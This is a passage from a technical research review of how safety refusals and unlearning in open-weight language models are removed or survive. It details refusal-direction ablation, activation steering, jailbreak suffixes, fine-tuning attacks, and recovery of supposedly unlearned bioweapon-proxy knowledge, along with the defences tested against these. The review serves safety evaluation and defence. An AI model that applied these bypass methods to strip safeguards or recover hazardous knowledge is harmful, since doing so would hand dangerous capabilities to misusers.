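Layer contrast is also meant to make models more truthful, but its formula suggests a different effect on refusal. It favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. If refusal words gain probability between those layers, the method should make them more likely.

Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 0.05 at the earlier layer and 0.6 at the last, while "Sure" has 0.3 at both. If the choice is only between these two words, ordinary decoding gives "Sorry" a 67% probability. Under layer contrast, "Sorry" scores log(0.6/0.05) = log 12 and "Sure" scores log(0.3/0.3) = 0, so the probability of "Sorry" rises to 92%.

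The effect reverses if the refusal is already readable at the earlier layer. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.6 at both layers and "Sure" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, "Sure" gets 75% of the final probability. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the logit lens showed "sorry" becoming the top candidate only in the last quarter of the network, which fits the first case. The reasoning model whose deepest layers favoured "Okay" and pushed refusal words down is closer to the second.

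Even then, layer contrast has little effect on a confident refusal. Chuang and colleagues consider only words whose final probability is at least a tenth of the top word's. If "Sorry" has a final probability of 0.95, the threshold is 0.095. The other words share the remaining 0.05, so none can qualify, however much its probability rose. The method could therefore tip a close decision towards answering, but not overturn a firm refusal at that token.

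The experiments with DoLa and its variants described earlier measured truthfulness, not refusal. None of them shows layer contrast recovering harmful content. The nearest direct measurement comes from a related method designed to reduce toxic output, which Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DSCD*. It compares the last layer with a combination of three others. The toxic layer, T, is the one where the vectors for safe and unsafe text differ most. The safety layer, S, is the one whose word probabilities differ most from those of T, and the hallucination layer, H, is the one whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. With q for a word's probability at the last layer, the score is

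score(w) = log( q(w) / (H(w) − S(w) + T(w)) ).

Suppose a harmful word and a refusal word both have a final probability of 0.3. The harmful word has 0.1 at H, 0.05 at S and 0.4 at T, so its denominator is 0.45 and its score is −0.41. The refusal word has 0.1 at H, 0.2 at S and 0.2 at T, so its denominator is 0.1 and its score is 1.10. The method therefore strongly favors the refusal. As printed, the formula has no real value when S(w) is at least as large as H(w) + T(w).

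Dong and colleagues report that the method cut the average probability of toxic tokens by 48.7%. Reversing the signs of the three layers raised that probability by 11.2%, so the result depends on which layers the method favours. The next table gives the share of safe responses, first averaged over five tests and then for harmful questions without a jailbreak prompt.

| Model | Average, before | Average, after | Plain questions, before | Plain questions, after |
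|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 57.5% | 65.9% | 90.5% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 42.1% | 57.9% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.3% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 55.6% |

All three averages improved, but the two chat models became less safe on plain harmful questions. Qwen2 lost almost 7 points, even though the method was meant to make it safer. Because the formula also subtracts a toxic layer and adds back a safety layer, these figures do not show whether ordinary layer contrast would cause the same loss.

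## Removing the refusal direction

The steering vectors in those experiments weakened refusal as a side effect, whereas Arditi and colleagues set out to control it. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found that a single direction in each model's residual stream largely determines whether the model refuses. Later work has shown that refusal is more complicated than this, but the basic result has held up in many models.

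### Two causal tests

For each model, the researchers computed the refusal direction, r, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They calculated the difference between the two sets' mean activations at different layers and token positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate requests. Any two sets of prompts will differ in some direction, so the existence of r proves little. The evidence comes from how the models behave with and without it.

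Removing r tests whether refusal depends on it. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. After directional ablation removed r at every layer and token, the models refused less often and unsafe answers became common. To test whether r is enough to cause refusal, the researchers added it at one layer, and the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, asked to list the physical benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous.

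The removal can also be permanent. The residual stream is a sum of contributions c₁ + c₂ + …, and removing a direction from a sum gives the same result as removing it from every term. With r scaled to length 1 and I as the identity matrix,

(I − rrᵀ)(c₁ + c₂ + …) = (I − rrᵀ)c₁ + (I − rrᵀ)c₂ + …

Changing the parameters so that no component ever writes along r therefore has exactly the same effect as ablating r while the model runs.

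The researchers measured compliance more precisely on 159 requests from HarmBench. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation.

| Model | Unaltered, with system prompt | Ablated, with system prompt | Ablated, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
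| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's does not, but Arditi and colleagues found that the prompts' wording does not fully explain the difference. The last column matters more for open-weight models because anyone who can edit the parameters can also leave out the system prompt.

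They also examined how one jailbreak works. The jailbreak was a string of characters, optimised by an algorithm, that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests when added after them. The string lowered the component along r to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. Attention heads that normally write along r shifted their attention from the request to the string. This was one string in one model, but it suggests that a prompt can suppress the same signal that ablation deletes.

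Swain and Dutta's *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found something similar at a finer scale in five newer models. They split each model's computation into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and switched off one feature at a time. Switching off the most influential feature turned 82.5% of refusals into compliance. When an automated jailbreak reworded requests until the model answered, the activation of such features fell by up to 80%.

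### Several directions with one effect

Arditi and colleagues called r a refusal direction because of its effect on the model's behavior, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when information is missing or they cannot do what is asked. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crime were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests was nearly perpendicular to the one for needless refusals of harmless requests, with a similarity of −0.06.

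Yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. At high strength, a direction derived from questions that treat the model as human made Gemma refuse every harmful prompt and 97% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. Some directions led the model to object on moral grounds, and others led it to say that it is not a person or that the question was unclear. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that steering with directions for lack of knowledge and for safety changed the reason the model gave for refusing.

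Geometry accounts for part of this. If two directions of length 1, a and b, have a cosine of 0.5, adding 10a to a vector also adds 5 to its component along b. Steering strongly along either direction therefore also steers moderately along the other. Ablation transfers less well, because removing a from the vector b leaves b − 0.5a, whose component along b is still 0.75. This fits the results for Gemma, where ablating directions from a dataset of mostly non-safety refusals left refusal rates of about 30% to 50%.

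Shared connections later in the model probably matter too. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced which connections between components carry the effect of a refusal vector. In three models, about a tenth of the connections accounted for 85% of the effect. In two of those models, they compared vectors found by three different methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 but acted through largely the same connections, and the set found for one vector worked for the others. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

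### How many dimensions refusal occupies

If several directions control refusal, removing one might leave the others in place. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many a researcher must remove. For k perpendicular directions of length 1, ablation becomes

new h = h − (r₁·h)r₁ − … − (r_k·h)r_k.

They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality, t, as the value of k at which control levels off, both when adding directions to cause the behaviour and when removing them to stop it. An answer counts as a success only if it shows the intended change and remains coherent. They tested k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 requests in each test.

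Safety refusals were one-dimensional, in the sense that removing one direction was enough to stop them, even when the prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests. Removing more directions added little. Different ways of computing the direction often worked about equally well, so the one removed may not be the only one that works.

The results were different when the models were instructed to refuse everything. Llama kept refusing after the researchers removed five directions, and Qwen became incoherent. The safety direction also had little effect on these refusals. The reason may be that r mainly represents a judgement that a request is harmful, which a model doesn't make when it refuses to explain nuclear fusion because of an instruction.

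The one-dimensional result conflicts with *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which reports that ablating the safety direction worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B and suggests that redundant paths survived. Wang and colleagues tested the same model and found that one direction was enough. The earlier study estimated directions from as few as 32 prompts of each kind, while the later one used 200 pairs, and their methods differed in other ways. The poor response may therefore come from how the researchers found or removed the direction rather than from Llama itself.

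### Written reasoning can restore a refusal

In a reasoning model, refusal can persist in the chain of thought as well as in the activations, because the model reads its own reasoning before it answers. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 JailbreakBench requests that the model always refused. They steered the model away from refusal along the difference-in-means direction and varied how they handled its reasoning.

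| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

The model's written reasoning strengthens whichever decision it supports. Keeping the original reasoning, which argued for refusal, cut compliance under steering from 70% to 39%. Reasoning written under steering still produced 48% compliance after the steering stopped.

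This gives little protection in practice, because someone who steers an open-weight model does not need to preserve its old reasoning. The 94% figure is the relevant one for misuse. The experiment used a single model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning caused the change.

They also found that a search for stock refusal phrases recognised only 36% of the refusals in 50 responses they had labelled by hand. A study that relied on such a search would greatly overstate this model's compliance. For their main results, they used a safety classifier, which identified 84% of refusals.

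### A steering audit of eight open models

In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025) used steering to audit the safety of eight open models. They tested two methods, Universal Steering and Representation Engineering. Both find a direction for jailbroken behaviour and add it to the model's internal vectors, so neither is directional ablation. Universal Steering learns its directions from labelled prompts and steers every layer. Representation Engineering finds the main direction of variation in the differences between paired prompts, and steers only the layers where it has the most influence.

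A model still refuses when the steering is weak and produces gibberish when it is strong. The team searched between these extremes for the strength that produced the most compliance on 10 requests, then used that strength on 100 others.

| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
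| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe gpt-oss-120B as robust to both methods. But they found no strength at which the model mostly complied, so the zeros come from a failed search, which rules out only the directions, layers and strengths they tried.

Results for three other models in the table show that a single failure can be misleading. An auditor who used only Universal Steering would have concluded that Qwen3-0.6B and Phi4-3.8B were almost immune, and one who used only Representation Engineering would have cleared Phi4-14B. Yet the other method got each of these models to comply with more than half the requests. Both methods failed on gpt-oss-120B, which is stronger evidence than one failure, but a third method might still succeed.

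*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) draws the same distinction about its own failures. It tested steering on models it had trained to resist jailbreaks. Subtracting a refusal direction clearly undid the defence in two Qwen3 models but had only partial effects in three others, including gpt-oss-20B, which gave the highest rate in the SRI audit. A better search for each model might find stronger vectors, according to the paper.

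### Willingness and ability

The SRI audit measured models' willingness to answer. Its judge, another language model, sorted each response into refusal, gibberish, redirection or compliance, without checking whether compliant answers were correct. In the paper's own example of compliance, Qwen3-0.6B was asked how to counterfeit money and gave three steps, two of which amounted to using a fake banknote. The judge's assessment cited the answer's specific instructions as a strength. Wang and colleagues went further and instructed their judge not to reject a response merely because it was incorrect.

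There is still a good argument that ablation can also restore ability. The method estimates r from requests alone, without any harmful answers, and then only removes r from the model, so it cannot teach the model any chemistry. If an ablated model gives a correct answer, the knowledge behind it must have survived safety training. How useful the answers are depends on how much the model knew and how much damage the ablation does.

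Removing the refusal direction does little damage to general ability. Arditi and colleagues compared models before and after ablation on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and on tests of science and school mathematics. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores changed by −1.4 to +1.5 percentage points. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found similarly small changes in six newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The largest drop in MMLU was 2.1 points, in Qwen3-32B, and four of the other five models scored slightly higher after ablation. Ablating a random direction also changed scores little.

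The exception was TruthfulQA, where ablation lowered the five large models' scores by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to subjects that models refuse. Although the previous experiments found that steering towards truthfulness can weaken refusal, removing refusal did not make these models more truthful.

Ability tests can also miss changes in how a model judges a situation. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a preregistered study of 21,600 decisions, found that abliterated models in two families became more optimistic. In an exploratory analysis, they also used fewer hedging words, although their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. Less hedging could make wrong answers harder for users to recognise.

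None of this directly measures the accuracy of answers that a model used to refuse, since models answer MMLU questions anyway. Harmful answers are hard to grade, and a grader also needs to know how well the model would have done without safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and measured

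tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. One attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, carried a tax of about 91%, which would leave an accuracy of roughly 8%. That attack could look highly successful if a judge counted only refusals.

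But breaking refusal does not have to reduce accuracy much. Fine-tuning the model to answer again reduced it only slightly, as did filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions. Nikolić and colleagues did not test directional ablation, but it should have a similarly small effect because, like fine-tuning, it leaves the question as the user wrote it. The attacks that reduced accuracy more surround the question with distracting text or translate it.

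Newer models also lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 prompt-based jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. Opus lost only 2% under the strongest attack. Nikolić and colleagues had compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found no such advantage for larger models. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study used ciphers, which stronger models were better at decoding.

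Across the Claude models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that relied mainly on recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by about 40%. Performance may therefore drop on long tasks even when single answers get no worse. It is unknown how far this applies to ablation, because an ablated model doesn't have to decode a cipher or maintain an elaborate role.

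The experiment on censored Chinese models comes closest to a direct test of ablation. There ablation restored willingness in both models, but accurate content much more clearly in the larger one. For dangerous subjects, the best estimate is that an ablated model performs about as well as the same model would have without refusal training. With Llama 2 7B, which gets fewer than half of MMLU's questions right, that is not very well. With a strong current model it could be very well indeed. (Unlearned models need separate treatment, because training may have damaged the knowledge itself.)

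### Training refusal to survive ablation

If refusal is easy to remove because it depends on one direction, a developer could try to spread it over many directions. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They trained three models on longer refusals that give a neutral overview of the subject, refuse, and then explain why. The next table compares ordinary and defended models on 550 harmful questions.

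| Model | Refusals after ablation, ordinary | Refusals after ablation, defended | Defended model's MMLU before ablation | Defended model's MMLU after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

In two of the models, ablation now lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with general ability. That would help a defender, because an attacker would have to damage the model to remove its refusals. But the refusal score came from a judge that classified responses as safe or unsafe, so an evasive or garbled reply could count as a refusal. After ablation, 11% of the defended Llama model's responses were incoherent.

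A second approach hides the direction from attempts to estimate it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the internal signal for refusal with random substitutes and adjusted later parts of the model to recognise them. This raised the refusal score after ablation by only 2.16 points in Llama-3-8B. It raised the score by 14.70 points in Gemma-2-9B, but that model lost more of its usefulness.

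Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead trained models so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would find. If p = r·h is a request's component along that direction, the separability of the two groups is

d = (average p on harmful − average p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless).

Suppose the averages are 7 and 1 and both variances are 2. Then d = 36/4 = 9, and the groups are easy to tell apart. If training moves the averages to 4.2 and 3.8, d falls to 0.16/4 = 0.04, and subtracting one average from the other reveals very little. Training only to reduce d might destroy refusal, so the training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. The model then has to recognize harmful requests in a way that ablating r does not remove.

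The researchers compared their method with six earlier defences on eight models, under four attacks that edit a model's parameters and one that uses prefilling. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the difference-in-means direction gave a harm score (from 0 to 1) of 0.801 without a defence and 0.052 with theirs. The most effective attack, which searches automatically for the best settings, still reached 0.171 with their defence.

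Brugere and colleagues also checked whether the attacked model still worked. Truong's method lowered the harm score after ablation to 0.041, slightly better than theirs, but only 54% of the model's responses were coherent. Another defence lowered average harm to 0.003 in a small Llama model, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests designed to look suspicious. Two of the earlier defences barely protected Qwen2.5-7B from ablation. To account for such failures, the researchers combined harm, retained MMLU accuracy and the worst of three measures of response quality into one score. Their method averaged 0.799 across the eight models, compared with 0.563 for the next best and 0.469 for undefended models.

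The attacks mostly estimated the direction from prompts that overlapped with the defence's training data, which may have made the defence look stronger than it is. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who searches for a new direction by trial and error on the defended model. That is an obvious next step, because several distinct directions can control refusal. Brugere and colleagues say that their method makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

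The defence could also make monitoring less reliable. *EEG-Defender*, the early-layer alarm described above, relies on a gap between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Training that brings those averages together along the main direction in which they differ could weaken such an alarm, although a monitor that uses other directions might still work. Nobody appears to have tested the defence and the alarm together.

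Fine-tuning remains a simpler way round all of these defences. The Qwen1.5 experiments showed that training on a few hundred harmful examples can be enough to make a safety-trained model comply often. Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate threat and did not test it, so their results show resistance to only one family of edits, and an attacker could use many others.

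## Hazardous knowledge that was supposed to be unlearned

If unlearning works, an attacker who gets past a model's refusals gains nothing, because the model can't produce the correct answer. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning works in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared two unlearning methods and one kind of refusal training on copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, then measured how many correct answers they could recover from each copy.

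### Scoring knowledge that a model does not state

The questions came from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark for unlearning. Its biology part has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. WMDP also supplies two sets of scientific papers. The forget set covers the hazardous subjects of the questions, and the retain set covers general biology that the model should still know after unlearning.

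The researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and count the most probable one as the model's answer. A model that would have written "I'm sorry" therefore still gets a score, and a model that guesses at random gets about 25%.

The unprotected model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4%. If it either knows an answer or guesses at random, and k is the share of answers it knows, then

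score = k + (1 − k)/4.

A score of 64.4% gives k = 0.53, so the model knew roughly half of the answers before anyone tried to remove them.

### Three protections

The refusal training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let R be the probability of an answer under the new model divided by its probability under the original. The quantity that training reduces is

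DPO loss = −log σ( β [log R(refusal) − log R(hazardous answer)] ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the hazardous answer. Łucki and colleagues had another language model turn the hazardous papers into multiple-choice questions, then used the correct option as the rejected answer and a stock refusal as the preferred one. Their DPO model thus learned to avoid the right option on questions in the same format as the test. Ordinary safety training wouldn't teach that, and it probably helps explain why a model trained to refuse also scored close to chance.

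Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the refusal and only makes the hazardous answer less likely:

NPO loss = (2/β) log(1 + R(hazardous answer)^β).

With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, when R = 1. It falls to 0.19 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Training therefore has a weaker effect as the answer becomes less likely, which makes it more stable than lowering the probability without limit. This was not enough to keep the model working in pilot runs, so the researchers added a second term that rewards it for good answers on other subjects.

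Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the residual stream instead of the answers. It trains a few early layers to turn the vectors for hazardous text into a fixed random vector, and to leave the vectors for other text alone:

RMU loss = average ‖h − cu‖² on hazardous text + α × average ‖h − original h‖² on other text.

Here u is a random direction, c is its length, and α is the weight on the second goal. A hazardous term distorts the finished model's vectors for all the tokens that follow, and the model tends to write gibberish.

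### How much each tool recovered

The three protections brought the score down to between 27.9% and 29.9%, so a test of the models' ordinary answers would have rated them about equally effective. The table shows the scores after each attempt at recovery. The figure in brackets is the share of the lost accuracy that came back,

share recovered = (score after recovery − protected score) / (64.4 − protected score).

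For the logit lens on the DPO model, this is (48.2 − 27.9)/(64.4 − 27.9) = 20.3/36.5, or 56%.

| | DPO | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | 27.9% | 29.5% | 29.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 48.2% (56%) | 38.6% (26%) | 31.8% (6%) |
| Directional ablation | 50.7% (62%) | 45.1% (45%) | 64.7% (101%) |
| Optimised text before the question | 49.0% (58%) | 46.0% (47%) | 53.9% (70%) |
| Deleting selected weights | 50.4% (62%) | 40.4% (31%) | 54.0% (70%) |
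| Fine-tuning on five hazardous examples | 57.3% (81%) | 47.4% (51%) | 62.4% (94%) |

Even the 6% for the logit lens on RMU is probably too high. The researchers report the score from the best layer, and on the unprotected model that choice alone raised it from 64.4% to 66.2%. The 1.9-point gain on the RMU model is about what picking the best layer would produce without any recovery.

The paper gives two accuracy figures for the logit lens on the DPO model and doesn't explain the difference. Its table gives 48.2% for the best layer, but its text gives 56%, citing a graph of readings after each layer. A repeat of the test in chat format gave 50.7%. The share recovered, calculated from the 48.2% figure, is also 56%, which may be a coincidence. If the accuracy were 56%, the share would be 77%. With either figure, the logit lens recovers most from DPO and least from RMU.

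### Why the logit lens and ablation disagree

RMU looks like the strongest protection under the logit lens and the weakest under ablation, probably because its training adds a large disturbance to the vector without erasing what was there.

Suppose the original vector h has length 1 and is at right angles to u, and that c = 10. The squared distance from h to the target 10u is 1 + 100 = 101. If training adds 10u to h, this falls to 1. Erasing h as well would only reduce it from 1 to 0, so training can get 99% of the improvement without erasing anything. The logit lens then fails because the scores for the four letters depend mainly on 10u, which is the same for every question. Ablating u removes the added 10u and leaves h intact.

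This account is simplified, but the measurements fit it. Ablation in only the three layers RMU had retrained restored the full score, and ablation in just one of them brought it to 56.7%. The later layers could still retrieve the answers once they received clean input.

The DPO model shows the opposite pattern. In the unprotected model, the logit lens can read correct answers from layer 19 of 32 onwards. Refusal training seems to have left part of that computation intact and changed how the model uses the result, so the logit lens can still find many of the answers when applied before the final layers. But the change is spread over many layers. Ablation in a single layer of the DPO or NPO model raised the score to 38% at most, and even ablation in every layer failed to recover a good part of the lost score.

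Every tool except the logit lens recovered less hazardous knowledge from the NPO model than from the other two protected models, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign that NPO may remove knowledge more deeply. But some of the missing biology could reflect general damage from the training or from the attempt at recovery. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the original model scored 58.1%, the NPO model 52.1% and the NPO model after ablation 45.6%. Fine-tuning also suggests that the knowledge was not deeply removed. Ten examples from the retain set, which leaves out the hazardous subjects, raised the NPO model's hazardous biology score to 52.7%, and a thousand restored the full score for all three protections. General biology could hardly have taught the model the specific hazardous facts, so most of them must have survived.

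### Access to the original model

The ablation in the table differs slightly from the one that removes refusals. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues found a direction by subtracting the original model's average vector from the protected model's on the same hazardous questions. Someone who has the original model has no reason to unlock the protected one, so the practical danger is lower than the 101% for RMU suggests.

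It is still good evidence about what the protected model contains, because a few dozen fixed directions can't supply the right answer letters for hundreds of different questions.

The researchers also estimated the directions without the original model, by comparing the protected model's vectors for hazardous questions with its vectors for ordinary text or general test questions. These directions raised the score to 52.5% to 54.6% for RMU, 42.2% to 49.4% for NPO and 47.8% to 56.1% for DPO. For RMU, they still recovered about two thirds or more of the lost score. For the other two protections, using the original model gave no clear advantage.

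### A correct letter and a usable ability

These scores are stronger evidence of dangerous ability than a count of compliant answers, but the benchmark is still a proxy, as its name indicates. Someone who can recall isolated facts may be unable to plan a procedure or notice when it has gone wrong, so the scores don't show a usable ability.

With some of the optimised texts placed before a question, the RMU model could hold a conversation again and would discuss the hazardous subject, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Other texts restored most of its multiple-choice score but not its ability to converse normally.

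The cybersecurity part of WMDP gives weaker evidence because the original model scored only 42.6% and so had less knowledge to lose. Ablation raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.6%, recovering 93% of the points lost to unlearning. It broke the NPO model, whose MMLU score fell to about chance.

### Repeating the test on newer methods

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, repeated the comparison with nine protections, including variants of all three above. Ablation removed most of the difference between them. After ablation, the RMU model scored 64.0%, an NPO variant 62.4% and a DPO variant 59.7%, compared with 64.5% for the unprotected model. The most resistant of the nine regained about 74% of what it had lost. The NPO model's partial recovery in the earlier experiment therefore seems to have depended on how the researchers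 trained it, and is poor evidence that NPO deletes knowledge.

The team's models had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity. When the team estimated the directions from cybersecurity texts alone, ablating them still raised the RMU model's biology score from 28.0% to 61.2%. The ablation apparently removed a general disturbance that either subject could trigger.

Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They argue that unlearning teaches the model to break down when it sees certain words, so those words should also disrupt it in a harmless question. Adding two-word phrases from the hazardous texts to MMLU questions did lower the RMU model's score, from 57.0% to 52.7%. To make the model less sensitive to stray words, the team added small random noise to the vectors for ordinary text during training. This made several of the other models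 much steadier on such questions. But it didn't consistently prevent the hazardous knowledge from being recovered, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text generally recovered more of it from models trained with noise than from those trained without.

A later method replaces RMU's random vector with a meaningful one. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained models so that the vector for hazardous text becomes

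target h = original h + cv,

where v is a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. The researchers wanted to find out whether the choice of v gives some control over how an unlearned model behaves, and it did. With the truthfulness direction, Zephyr-7B's score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, while its hazardous knowledge appeared to vanish.

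The formula itself says that the original vector stays in the sum, and ablation confirmed it.

| Direction added | Before recovery | Logit lens, last layer | Fine-tuning, five examples | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 26.8% | 59.0% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 62.8% |
| Sentiment | 26.5% | 25.8% | 29.1% | 63.8% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 26.6% | 44.8% | 62.5% |

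The original model scored 63.9%, so ablation undid nearly all of the unlearning in every case. In the truthfulness row, an auditor who tried the logit lens and a brief round of fine-tuning would have found no trace of the knowledge and might have declared it gone. *Beyond forgetting* doesn't claim that the method improves robustness, and it acknowledges that the mechanism may not truly erase anything.

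### Tampering as a stress test

Each tool misses something, so an auditor needs to know which tests are worth running. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing eleven attacks. Five changed only the model's input, and six tampered with the model itself by altering its internal vectors or parameters. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods and saved copies at several stages. Together with one model from earlier work, this gave them 65 models. They also tested nine public versions of the same model, eight of them trained to refuse more reliably.

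The next table gives biology scores for the best copy from each unlearning method. The last column shows ratings, from 0 to 1, of the model's written answers to ordinary questions.

| Method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
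| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Circuit breaking looks excellent in the first two columns of scores and fails in the third. Only tamper attack resistance held up against tampering, and it did so in a model that could barely write. To compare methods fairly, Che and colleagues subtract the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

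unlearning score = (drop on WMDP − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP score − 0.25).

For circuit breaking, the WMDP score fell by 0.44 and the team's combined measure of general ability fell by 0.01, so the unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96. For tamper attack resistance, the two drops were 0.42 and 0.38, which gives 0.09. The unlearning score is higher when a method suppresses hazardous knowledge without reducing general ability, but it doesn't account for attacks, so a method can score 0.96 even if someone who can edit the model can recover 91% of the lost accuracy.

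Every fine-tuning attack was small, using at most 16 updates and 128 examples. In six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 points.

Even when only a model's developer can edit it, the developer can use fine-tuning attacks to get a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might extract. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack in 64 of the 65 unlearned models. As a check, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a private input attack whose details the rest of the team did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack in 60 of the 65 models, but five exceptions are too many to treat the estimate as a guarantee.

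Some gentler forms of tampering also predicted which models were weak against input attacks. These included small changes to the internal vectors, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text. When the researchers predicted the result of the worst input attack from four other results, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose modestly, from 0.77 when all four were input attacks to 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. Tampering results probably help because different attacks exploit related weaknesses. Three quantities captured 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked on each model, whereas about eleven would have been needed if the attacks had nothing in common.

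All 65 models descend from one original, and most are successive copies from the same few training runs, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. Among the nine versions trained mainly for refusal, fine-tuning again tended to work better than input attacks. Nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack.

### Detecting suppressed knowledge without an attack

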